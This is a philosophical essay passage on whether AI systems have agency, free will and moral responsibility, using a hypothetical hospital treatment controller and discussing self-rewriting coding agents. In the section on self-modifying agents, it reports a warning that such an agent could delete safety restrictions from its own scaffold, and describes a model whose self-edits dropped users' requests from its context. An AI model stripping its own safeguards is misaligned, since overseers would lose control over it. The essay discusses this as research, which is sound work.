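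List's conditions rule out the thermostat earlier. Causal control requires an agent's intentional states to make the difference to its behaviour, so the set point counts only if it is something like a desire. List sees no need to describe the set point that way, since a mechanical description of the thermostat works just as well.

This reply relies mostly on intentional agency, but causal control still matters when a system's goals don't determine what it does. Suppose the hospital installs a rule that orders fluids for every patient above 0.15, whatever the controller selects. The objective may still rank fluids first for the patient at 0.20, but changing it would no longer change whether fluids are ordered. Even a system with real beliefs and desires would lack causal control over that order.

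Without such a rule, the Stage 3 system has the causal structure that List describes, but it may still fail on intentional agency, since he denies that a chess computer that works in a similar way has free will. Systems built on language models have a better claim to free will. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela examined two such agents and concluded that they meet all three conditions. List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but does not claim that current systems have free will. He also avoids Martela's term "functional free will", because it may suggest a lesser version of some physical kind of free will.

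### Deterministic code and alternatives

The most obvious objection to saying that software has alternatives is that the code is deterministic. Given the readings, the program and the exact state of the server, only one order can follow, so it is hard to see how the system could have ordered anything else.

List's answer again depends on levels of description. Suppose the server could be in either of two exact physical states, A or B, and both count as "the system has new readings and is choosing a treatment". The electronics lead from A to an order for fluids and from B to a transfer, with no chance involved in either case. But relative to the coarser state that A and B share, both orders are possible. List argues that the possibilities at the level of agency are the ones that matter for free will, because we explain choices at that level. Political scientists who explain a vote, for instance,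 assume that the voter could have chosen another party.

List adds that having alternatives does not make an agent unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant, but he still faces a choice.

List treats Martin Luther's case in the same way. When asked to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church, Luther allegedly replied, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Dennett takes this as evidence that a free choice doesn't need alternatives. List thinks Luther did have an alternative but could not take it without abandoning his values. Similarly, watching is one of the Stage 3 system's options even though it ranks last under the system's objective. Antibiotics are not an alternative because they are not among the system's options.

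The argument from levels applies less well to Stage 3 than to a voter. The best high-level explanation of an order includes the predicted risks and the objective, which together allow only one order unless two options tie. Other orders are possible only under a description that leaves out the losses. List can reply that the explanation still assumes three options to compare. That gives the system alternatives in the decision-theoretic sense, but not an open future at the level where we explain its behaviour.

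Adding randomness would make more than one outcome possible without giving the system more control. A language-model loop might order fluids in nine runs out of ten and a transfer in the tenth, because the program samples its words partly at random. *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (Fischer, 2006) distinguishes the possibility that something else happens, perhaps by accident, from an agent's ability to bring it about, and the tenth run shows only that possibility.

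In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022) accepts that a higher level can be indeterministic while the physical level is not, and that List's notion of choice is the right one for explaining behaviour. But he objects that theories of choice are not meant to establish when it is fair to hold somebody responsible. An economist can explain a purchase by options and preferences without asking whether the buyer had the kind of control that would justify blame. Wright argues that everyday psychology has the same limit, because a theory can explain our practices without justifying them.

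He also argues that the physical location of our bodies limits what we can do as agents, so the two levels are not as independent as List needs them to be. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, attacks the same point with a probabilistic model. He starts from assumptions List is committed to and derives that physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise.

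These objections matter less to an engineer who wants to know why the system ordered fluids and how to change its orders. The engineer can answer both questions from the objective and the estimates, whether or not determinism rules out free will. The objections matter a great deal to anyone who wants to use List's conditions as a test for responsibility. List treats free will as necessary for responsibility but not sufficient.

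### Responsiveness and ownership

Fischer and the philosopher Mark Ravizza distinguish regulative control, which requires that the agent could have done otherwise, from guidance control, which depends only on how the action actually came about. An agent has guidance control of an action if the mechanism that produces the action responds suitably to reasons and is the agent's own. Their term resembles Frankfurt's, but their standard is much higher because they want the kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

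In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a man sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save it and decides not to bother. Unknown to him, someone was standing by to force the same decision on him if he had been about to choose differently. He could not have decided to help, but nobody interfered, and they judge him responsible for his decision. Fischer concedes that such cases do not decisively prove that responsibility never requires alternatives.

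The example follows a pattern Frankfurt introduced in 1969, and Di Nucci argues that it conflicts with Frankfurt's later account of action. If the intervener took over, the man would no longer be guiding the decision, so it would not be his action. On that view he did have an alternative, which was not to act. Fischer would probably find this alternative too slight to matter, since he argues that having an involuntary twitch as the only alternative could not by itself make anyone responsible.

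The hospital could have a backup program of this kind that replaces any order other than fluids with an order for fluids. If the controller selects fluids anyway, the backup does nothing. To assess guidance control, an investigator should therefore leave out the backup and ask how the controller, objective and outcome model would have responded to different reasons.

Responding to reasons has two parts, recognising them and reacting to them. Fischer and Ravizza require a richer pattern of recognition than of reaction, since people often see a good reason and fail to act on it. One test case is Fred, who has stayed indoors for ten years out of fear of open spaces but would leave if his house were on fire. Their original account counts him as responsive enough, because he can react to some reason to leave. The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that Fred's fear is too strong for him to count as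 responsive enough, and Fischer is willing to raise the standard.

The Stage 3 system has almost the opposite problem from Fred. It recognises very few reasons, but it reacts whenever one of them changes which loss is smallest, as when it switches to a transfer because fluids have stopped working. If a patient refuses a transfer and the record has no field for refusals, the refusal doesn't affect its choice. It can therefore respond perfectly to risks and losses while missing almost everything else a nurse would consider. The Stage 1 alarm is narrower still, since it responds only to whether the risk is above 0.15 and can't weigh anything against that.

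Ownership is harder for the system to achieve. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually over the course of growing up. This has three conditions:

- the agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, with choices that affect the world;
- it accepts that it is a fair target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude;
- it holds these views of itself because of appropriate evidence.

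Mele's counterexample to the condition about fair targets is Phil, an otherwise ordinary adult. A philosopher has persuaded Phil that he is not a fair target of such reactions, yet he seems as responsible as anyone. Fischer is therefore prepared to drop this condition and keep the other two.

Even the shorter version excludes Stage 3. The outcome model represents how fluids affect patients, but not that the system's own orders cause the fluids to be given. It would make the same prediction whether the system or a doctor ordered them. An engineer could write "your orders affect patients" into the prompt of a language-model version, but the system might then repeat this only because somebody wrote it there. To meet the condition about evidence, the system would have to base its view of itself on what happened when it did and did not act.

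### A secret change to the objective

Suppose an engineer secretly cuts the multiplier in the objective from 100 to 10. For the patient whose risk under watching is 0.20, the system now orders watching instead of fluids. The new objective satisfies both of List's counterfactuals, just as the old one did. The system still responds to the same reasons but weights them differently. If the risk under watching rose to 0.40, for example, the loss from watching would rise to 4, and the system would order fluids again because their loss would be 2.4.

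If someone secretly altered a person's values in this way, we would doubt that the resulting actions were fully the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza can explain this doubt because their account is historical. The person took responsibility for one way of making decisions, and somebody else replaced it. List's conditions don't mention history, so they don't distinguish between the two objectives.

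But the historical explanation doesn't carry over to Stage 3, because the system never took responsibility for the original objective either. It only applied the objective the hospital wrote. On this account, the engineer has interfered with the hospital's control over its software, not with the software's control over itself. The view in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* could still distinguish the altered system from the original, because the altered objective makes the system malfunction if its proper function is still to treat patients as the hospital intended.

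Other people wrote the objective, but that can't be the whole problem, since parents and teachers also shape what a person values. A person can later examine those values and keep or reject them. No component at Stage 3 can examine the multiplier and keep or reject it, whether it is 100 or 10.

### Measuring control by effects

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, proposes a way to measure control that leaves goals out altogether. To throw a stone, in this sense, is to make the world reliably different from how it would otherwise have been. The measure asks how much a system's feasible actions could change later states outside it:

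capacity = the maximum of I(A; Y) over all ways of choosing among the feasible actions

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and Y is some later state of the outside world. The mutual information, I(A; Y), is the average number of bits that observing Y reveals about A. Two actions with reliably different results give a capacity of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. If each of two actions has its intended result 90% of the time and the other's result 10%, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. Sequences that need more resources than the system has do not count as feasible.

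A system with only one possible action scores zero, however large its effects. An observer already knows which action it took, so observing the world can't reveal anything more about that action. Given readings of 100, 20 and 2, the ward score has only one possible output, so it gets zero even if everyone on the ward rushes to respond to that number.

Tsiokos calculated the measure for a small simulated world in which a system moves left or right around a ring. Making the system more skilled, so that its moves went wrong less often, raised its median capacity over two steps from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. The order of moves could matter too. In another version, making the effect of a move depend on its timing raised the capacity over two steps from 1.12 to 1.66 bits but left the capacity over one step at 1.05.

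The result depends on which outside state, Y, the investigator chooses. At Stage 3, if Y is the entry in the ordering system, three reliably distinct orders give a capacity of about 1.58 bits. If Y is whether the patient deteriorates, the available risks are 0.20, 0.14 and 0.08, and the capacity is about 0.02 bits, because a single patient's outcome reveals very little about which treatment was chosen. A low score does not mean that the system's choices are unimportant, since cutting the risk from 0.20 to 0.08 would be a large medical benefit.

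The result also depends on what the investigator counts as an action. Tsiokos describes a "schedule trap", in which an outside timetable determines what happens next and an observer mistakes it for the system's choice. The mistaken model gives 1 bit when the correct value is zero. It would be a similar mistake to say that the Stage 1 alarm chooses between sound and silence, because the patient's risk determines which occurs. A sceptic could say the same of Stage 3, because its readings and fixed objective determine every order. The measure can't resolve that dispute, because the investigator has to decide which actions are feasible before calculating it.

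Tsiokos says explicitly that the results establish nothing about goals. The capacity would be the same if the hospital replaced the controller with a random number generator that picked among the same three orders.

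## What it takes to change one's own behaviour

The Stage 3 system orders fluids for a patient when the predicted risk is 0.20 and stops once the risk has fallen. Both actions follow from the same policy, so the next patient with the same readings, predicted risks and costs would also get fluids. A system can therefore control its orders, in some sense, without being able to change the policy it uses to choose them.

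### Four kinds of change

People who say that a system "changed its behaviour" may mean any of four things:

| Change | Example on the ward | How people can cause it | When the system can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different output from the same rule | The score is 0.20 for one patient and 0.10 for another | Entering different readings | Stage 3 |
| A changed rule | The same readings now lead to a different order | Refitting a model or editing a threshold | Stage 4 |
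| A changed method of learning | New results count for more than before | Editing the formula that updates the estimates | Stage 5 |
| A changed objective | Freeing a bed now matters more than avoiding a transfer | Editing the costs or the multiplier | Stage 5 |

At Stages 0 to 2, the outputs vary only because patients differ and staff enter their readings. At Stage 3, the system's own orders alter the readings it receives next, so it is partly responsible for its new outputs, but its policy stays the same. A Stage 4 system can revise its policy, but the learning procedure is one of the components that only a Stage 5 system can replace.

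What changed in a system is a separate question from who changed it. The January refit changes the ward score's rule, and the engineer who secretly cut the multiplier changed the objective, but the system made neither change. A change can also come partly from the system and partly from its engineers, as when a Stage 4 system revises its policy using a formula that engineers wrote.

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency on a similar scale. At the lowest level, a controller follows a fixed policy. Higher levels let it adjust its parameters and memory, switch between strategies, rearrange its components and finally revise its goals, all while it is running. They call a system autonomous if it works without outside help, but agentic only if it can alter the elements that determine its actions. By this definition, the Stage 3 system would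 have no agency even if it ran the ward all night.

### Ashby's homeostat

A system can change its own rule with very simple machinery. In the 1940s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device made of four connected units. Each unit has a magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The magnet's position sets the strength of an electric current, which flows to the other three units and back into its own. The currents turn the magnets, so every magnet affects all the others.

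The device works as follows:

1. Somebody pushes a magnet away from the centre, which changes the currents.
2. If the connections have suitable strengths and directions, the new currents bring the magnets back. This is the first loop, and it works much like a thermostat.
3. If the connections are unsuitable, the currents drive the magnets further out until one of them passes a set limit.
4. A switch in that unit then moves to the next of 25 positions, each of which gives the unit different connections. Ashby took the settings from a table of random numbers.
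5. If the magnets are still outside their limits a few seconds later, the switch moves again. It stops when the magnets stay within their limits.

Steps 3 to 5 form the second loop, which rewires the first loop when it fails. In a simplified version with one magnet, suppose the connection multiplies any deviation by a fixed number every second. With a multiplier of 0.5, a push of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1. With 1.5, it grows to 12, 18, 27, 40.5 and about 61, past a limit of 45. If the switch then happens to set the multiplier to −0.5, the magnet swings to about −30, 15 and −8, and soon comes to rest.

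When Ashby reversed a connection by hand while the homeostat was running, the magnets would swing to their limits, the switches would start to move, and the device would settle again with different wiring. He called the device's ability to do this ultrastability.

The homeostat changes its own rule, although no part of it predicts what a new connection will do. A switch has no information about what went wrong and doesn't compare the next position with the others. The device can't change the limits or the random settings, which Ashby chose.

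A device that makes no predictions has to search blindly. The homeostat's four switches have 390,625 combinations of positions, and it succeeds only because many of them work. A device with 20 parts, each with an even chance of being right, would need about a million attempts on average to get all 20 right at once. At three seconds per attempt, that would take over a month.

The hospital could build the same kind of second loop around its Stage 1 alarm. Software would draw a new random threshold after any month in which too many patients deteriorated, and otherwise keep the current one. The alarm would then change its own rule without an outcome model or a list of treatments. It would arguably pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, because it would settle on a different threshold if its effects changed. It would fail Miehling and colleagues' checklist, which requires an outcome model. That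 requirement seems worth keeping if "agent" is to mean something that acts on reasons, because nothing in the alarm would favour one threshold over another until it had tried them.

### Learning at Stage 4

The Stage 4 system changes its policy in a more directed way. Suppose again that a supplier delivers faulty fluid and nobody records it. For patients with readings of 100, 20 and 2, the outcome model estimates a risk of 0.14 with fluids, but the true risk is now 0.20. The system treats its original estimate as if it came from 100 past patients, of whom 14 deteriorated, and adds each new result:

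estimated risk with fluids = (14 + new deteriorations) / (100 + new patients)

If one in every five new patients deteriorates, the estimate rises slowly:

| New patients given fluids | Deteriorated | Estimated risk | Loss from fluids | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.140 | 15.0 | Fluids |
| 10 | 2 | 0.145 | 15.5 | Fluids |
| 15 | 3 | 0.148 | 15.8 | Fluids |
| 25 | 5 | 0.152 | 16.2 | Intensive care |

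The loss from intensive care is still 16, so the system starts ordering transfers after 25 patients. Only one estimate has changed, and it changed because of what happened after the system's own orders. The yearly refitting of the ward score also responds to results, but no component there uses them to choose between treatments.

The update can also go wrong. Even if the fluid is good and the true risk is 0.14, there is about a 20% chance that at least two of the first six patients deteriorate. That would raise the estimate to 0.151 or more, and the system would abandon a treatment that works. It would then get no further results from fluids for such patients, so it could not discover its mistake. Nor could it discover that the supplier had replaced the faulty batch after the switch. To find out in either case, the system would have to give fluids occasionally to a patient for whom it ranks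 them second, and the hospital might not allow that.

How soon the switch comes depends on the learning method. If the system treated its original estimate as worth only 20 past patients, one deterioration among the first five would raise the estimate to 0.152, and the order would change after five patients instead of 25. The system would protect patients from bad fluid sooner but react more to bad luck. At Stage 4, engineers have to choose between 100 and 20. A Stage 5 system could change the number on its own, for instance after detecting that it had often been slow to identify faulty supplies.

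Combining several kinds of change can cause new problems. Eslami and Yu point out that gradual adjustment and switching between strategies may each be stable alone but unstable together, particularly with delays. On the ward, the system waits up to 24 hours to find out whether a patient deteriorated. If it changes its learning method during that time, it may judge the new method by results from the old one.

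### Floridi and Sanders's criteria

The broad definition of an agent that even an earthquake satisfies is only a starting point for Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three narrower criteria:

- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

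The Stage 3 system is interactive, because new readings lead to new orders. It also has some autonomy in this sense if an internal clock starts an assessment every hour. Neither makes it adaptable. Almost any machine changes state, and a traffic light does so by a fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders call a system adaptable only if the rules themselves can change, which separates a system that has learned something from one that has only received a different input.

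It is easy to confuse responding to a new input with changing how one responds. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca illustrates the criteria with a self-driving car that learns of an obstacle and takes another route, and counts this as adaptive. But a route planner with a fixed rule would do the same, since the obstacle is just a new input. The car would be adaptable in the stricter sense if, for example, it came to avoid a road after repeatedly getting stuck there.

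Floridi and Sanders judge each criterion at a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer chooses to describe. Suppose a nurse sees only the readings and the orders. In March, readings of 100, 20 and 2 led to fluids, and in April they lead to intensive care, so the nurse can correctly say that the rule has changed. An engineer who also sees the stored estimates can describe the system differently:

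order = F(readings, estimates)

F is the program, including the controller, and it is the same in April as in March. Only its input estimates have changed, and another fixed formula updates them. At the engineer's level, the Stage 4 system is a fixed rule applied to a larger state. Similarly, the homeostat looks adaptable only to an observer who leaves its switch positions out of its state.

One of the main objections comes from Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008). In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, they distinguish a user's view of a program from its designer's view, and imagine a program controlled by a table. If the program can't modify the table, its designer can see this even when a user can't. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program is not a moral agent, but accept that one with a fully modifiable table might meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

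The objection is right that a user may think a system is adaptable only because they don't know its program. But by List's argument about levels, a fixed rule at a lower level does not make the nurse's description false. The test is whether the chosen level includes what matters to whoever is asking. The hospital cares about which treatment a given patient gets, and that has changed.

Figà-Talamanca objects instead that the criteria are too permissive. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When the animal fetches an object, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that a tentacle is interactive, autonomous and adaptive but isn't an agent, because its movements make sense only as part of what the octopus is doing. He thinks the same of AI systems, which he would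 describe in relation to the people who use them or the wider social and technical system.

The tentacle argument is a good reason not to call the Stage 4 outcome model an agent. The model revises its own estimates, but they affect patients only through the controller. The argument is less convincing against calling the whole Stage 4 system an agent. That system has an objective and chooses between treatments, so an observer can explain why a patient went to intensive care without referring to anything the hospital was doing at the time.

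### A frozen model with notes

A new input is harder to distinguish from a new rule when a language model keeps notes. Suppose the hospital uses the language-model loop, and the model's parameters never change. After each patient, the scaffold prompts the model to write a short note and adds all the notes to the next prompt. After several failures, the notes include "fluids have not helped recent patients with these readings", and the model starts to request intensive care.

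The model itself still applies the same rule, and its output differs because the prompt is different. But the model and its notes together now follow a different rule, because a patient with the same readings gets a different order. This has the same structure as Stage 4, with sentences in place of the estimates. So we can't tell whether the system has learned just from knowing that the parameters are frozen.

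Miehling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation. In contextual adaptation, a system responds to its context. In parametric adaptation, it updates how it maps situations to actions. In reflective adaptation, a person might give up trial and error and start to reason from rules. They class a language model's adjustments as contextual. Eslami and Yu put memory and parameter changes on the same level. Downes (2026) summarises a paper with a stricter requirement, that an agent keep updating its parameters from its experience in use. That paper calls a system "agentive" if its abilities come from its internal organisation, and merely "agentic" if outside tools and workflows direct it.

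Notes are more flexible than estimates but probably less reliable. The Stage 4 formula always gives five deteriorations the same weight, whereas a language model may ignore a note or apply it to patients it wasn't about.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some recent systems go beyond notes and edit the programs that run them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected success. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, because in practice nobody can prove that most such changes will help.

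Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round:

1. The system picks a "parent" from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks, starting with ten and adding more if it does well.
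4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests changes to real software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included more precise editing tools and a way to make several attempts and choose the best. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, so some of the gain was general. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents had also become better at making improvements.

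The system changed its own rule, but the language model's parameters stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues decided what counted as a better rule by choosing the tests, the criteria for keeping agents in the archive and the method of selecting parents, and the system could not edit any of these.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also edit its method of improvement. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The first does the task, and the second rewrites both. On a robotics problem, the median score of the best agents rose from 0.060 to 0.372. On predicting whether conferences would accept research papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71, although the original agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format.

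The clearest evidence of a changed method comes from a transfer test. The team took the rewriting part from earlier runs, froze it and had it improve a basic agent that graded solutions to mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds it raised the agent's accuracy from 0 to 0.62, while the original rewriting part typically achieved no improvement in the same number of rounds. The agent again started at 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from correcting the format, but the original rewriting part had the same chance to do this.

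Hyperagents also started recording what they had tried. According to one stored note, an agent's accuracy at judging papers had fallen to 52% because an earlier change "over-corrected", and a later note describes a new approach. This looks much more like having a reason for a change than anything in the homeostat does. But the language model, tasks and evaluation method were still fixed, as was the selection of parents in the main experiments.

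Letting a system rewrite itself does not guarantee that it will improve. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave four language models a scaffold of only 49 lines. Each model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records and edited the scaffold it was running on, and it did this five times. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on tasks the models had not seen:

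| Model | Original scaffold | Its own final scaffold | Scaffold by professional engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna made itself worse by misdiagnosing its own failures. To save space, it had added code that deleted old parts of a conversation, sometimes including the user's request. Runs then took longer because the model lacked information it needed. The model concluded that it was repeating useless attempts, so it cut the stored history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three rounds. The homeostat, by contrast, keeps trying other settings while its magnets are out of bounds. Xu's method accepts any edit that runs, without checking whether the new version scores better.

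Other systems add checks or make changes more quickly. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes its own code in response to problems in its everyday work. Language models review the changes first, but they may share the agent's blind spots. The agent set records on three benchmarks. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task.

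Xu warns that an agent with this power could delete safety restrictions from its own scaffold, so Xu kept all the safeguards in parts the agent could not edit. On the ward, a limit on how many bags of fluid a patient may receive should be in the ordering system, not in code that a Stage 5 system can replace.

### Choosing means and choosing ends

In all these experiments, the systems chose how to score well on measures that people had picked. Whether that is enough for agency depends partly on how broadly agency is defined. Miehling and colleagues require autonomy only in means, so a system can qualify while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. Barandiaran and colleagues require a norm that comes from the system itself. Figà-Talamanca cites a stricter view on which even the simplest organisms act to keep themselves going, while AI systems don't. He thinks a self-driving car that refuels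 when it runs low is no exception, because the AI system is preserving the car, not itself.

Chai and Railton observe that people set most of the goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless taxi a destination, and that the systems are free only to form sub-goals and plans. They add that agency in general doesn't have this limit, because humans and other animals also revise their final goals. An agent with built-in responses copes less well when circumstances change.

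A taxi driver doesn't choose the destination either, but is plainly an agent on the way there. The driver did choose the job and can refuse a passenger, but nobody chooses to want food or to dislike pain, and a hungry cat is an agent although it never decided that food was worth having. Choosing the means to an end therefore seems to be enough for basic agency. The ability to question one's ends adds something important, but requiring it for all agency would exclude most animals.

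Choosing an end is also harder to describe than it sounds. A Stage 5 system can change the multiplier in its objective, but it needs a standard for deciding whether to do so. Suppose it uses its present objective, in which the multiplier is 100. For the patient at 0.20, a multiplier of 10 would lead it to order watching, which has a loss of 20 under the present objective, compared with 15 for fluids. A multiplier of 150 would lead it to order intensive care, which has a loss of 16. Both changes would lead to a higher loss than fluids, so the system would keep the multiplier at 100.

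Engineers could add a higher objective for judging the first one, but the multiplier would then be a means to that higher objective, which would itself be fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about methods of improvement, where adding another level only moves the fixed part up. The system could also draw a new multiplier at random, as the homeostat draws new connections, but few people would call that choosing an end.

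People seem to revise their values by judging some of them against others. A Stage 5 system might do something similar if its objective had several parts. Suppose one part requires equal care for patients with equal risks, and another puts a higher cost on intensive care beds at weekends. The system could detect that the higher cost makes it treat Saturday's patients differently from Tuesday's, and lower the cost. The hospital would still have written both parts, but the system would have used one to revise the other. None of the self-modifying agents could revise its ends even to this extent, because people had fixed the tests used to evaluate every change.

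## Responsibility for what the system does

Suppose a patient on the ward deteriorates because the system kept ordering fluid from the faulty batch, and the family ask who is to blame. If the system at Stage 3, 4 or 5 is an agent, it may seem natural to blame the system.

But being an agent is not enough to make something blameworthy, as the cat stalking a bird shows. List points out that we can't influence an animal by giving it moral reasons, and that the animal can't justify what it did. Philosophers disagree about what further capacity an agent needs before it makes sense to blame it.

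The word "responsible" also has several meanings. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain's role made him responsible for the ship's safety, and his drinking caused the wreck. He is morally responsible only if he also had the necessary capacities, which he might have lacked if he drank because of extreme clinical anxiety. His employer has to pay for the losses either way. Similarly, the Stage 3 system helped cause the patient's deterioration even if it is not an agent, and the hospital may have to pay even if no one is to blame.

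The later stages mostly make it harder for people to foresee what the system will do. The Stage 4 policy depends on results that nobody knew in advance, but engineers still chose how fast the system learns. If they had given its original estimate the weight of 20 past patients instead of 100, it might have stopped choosing the faulty fluid after five patients instead of 25. The other 20 would then have gone to intensive care, where their risk was 0.08 instead of 0.20, and about two fewer of them would have deteriorated. The engineers may have had good reasons for choosing 100, but it was their choice. A Stage 5 system might have chosen the number itself, and the relevant human choice would then have been to let it do so.

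### Moral agency and feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they don't feel anything. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and protect the vulnerable just as humans do, without ever feeling guilt or sympathy. Véliz thinks it could do good and harm but couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are like it in some respects. Her argument has four premises:

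1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons and answer to others for what it does.
2. To do this, it must understand harm and benefit and care about them.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand and care about them in this way.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.

For the first premise, she gives the example of software that finds customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in the poorest areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The software can't wonder whether this is right or decide to quit, and neither can the Stage 3 system. If the hospital assigned a higher cost to intensive care for poor patients, the system would send fewer of them there.

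The second premise comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. Véliz writes that for an algorithm that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. The hospital's multiplier of 100 is one such weight.

Véliz supports the third premise by observing that people who think about injuring someone may flinch because they remember what pain is like. They need not have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. She doesn't think that feeling pain is enough for moral agency, because psychopaths can feel it but lack guilt and sympathy, and she doubts that they are full moral agents. She admits that she can't prove the fourth premise, but thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who believes that algorithms can feel.

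The third premise is the most controversial. List's conditions for responsibility do not mention feeling, and he thinks that some companies already meet them. A company can judge through its ethics committee that a plan is wrong, and then drop it, although the company feels no guilt. One could object that the committee's members do feel guilt. List answers that responsibility depends on whether the company as a whole responds to moral reasons, however it does so. This is a good answer for companies, but the example of companies does not show that a system without any members who can feel could respond to moral reasons in the same way.

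A student's examination essay, *Are current AIs moral agents?*, challenges the premise with a hypothetical case. A treatment permanently removes Joe's ability to feel pain or pleasure, but he keeps his principles and his ability to reason. He later kills the head of an important institute because he wrongly concludes that this will benefit humanity. Most people would probably blame him. But Joe had felt pain before the treatment, and the essay describes him as still feeling bad for people who suffer. A being that had never felt anything would be a better test, and it is much less obvious that people would blame it.

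Véliz also considers the objection that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. She replies that a program can only follow rough substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot never to make people cry, but vaccinating children makes them cry. Today's language models can easily handle that example, so this reply is weaker than it was in 2021. She also replies that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who make harmful ones will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful, but it does not show that algorithms are not moral agents. Two people can both be to blame for the same harm, so blaming a machine need not excuse its makers.

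### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, agree with Véliz but put more weight on self-awareness. They accept that human decisions have causes, just as a machine's outputs do. In their view, people are responsible because they can normally deliberate and can recognise a decision as their own. Holding someone responsible also has a social purpose, since it marks the conduct as wrong and encourages others to obey the rules. Blaming a diagnostic program would achieve neither, because nobody would regard the error as the program's own. The hospital could still suspend, reprogram or destroy the program, but only to prevent further harm. Part of this argument depends on public attitudes, which could change.

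They then discuss four arguments against leaving medical decisions entirely to machines:

- The training data come from people and contain mistakes.
- An attacker can reverse a system's diagnosis by changing a few pixels in a scan.
- Doctors can't explain the output of an opaque system to patients, who need an explanation to give informed consent.
- Medicine requires human intuition and creativity.

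Verdicchio and Perin do not find the first or last argument conclusive. Some systems may already be at least as accurate as professionals, and AlphaGo made a move that experts had not expected. They therefore rely mainly on the arguments from security and explanation. The need for explanation is a stronger objection to a single trained network than to the Stage 3 system, because a doctor could show the patient the Stage 3 system's table of risks and costs. But the doctor might still be unable to explain why the outcome model estimated a risk of 0.14 with fluids.

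Their main example is a doctor who relies on an imaging system that fails to detect a cancer. They propose a rule called the principle of confidence, which also applies to drivers and surgical teams. Each person may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly unless there are clear signs otherwise. A doctor could therefore normally rely on an approved system, but would have a duty to contradict it if there were concrete reasons to doubt it. The doctor would have such a reason if the Stage 3 system ordered a third bag of fluid for a patient whose readings had not changed.

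Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge that doctors may discover an error only by checking the system's work, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary. When the system runs overnight without a doctor, nobody is there to contradict it.

### Responsibility gaps

List is concerned that the blame people deserve may not match the harm that occurred. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List says there is a responsibility gap when an organisation or machine does something for which a person would have been responsible, and nobody is fully responsible for it. In the ferry case, he would close the gap by holding the company itself responsible.

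A gap is not enough to justify blaming whatever caused the harm, since nobody would blame a hurricane. List sets three conditions for being fit to be held responsible:

- moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately;
- knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it;
- control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

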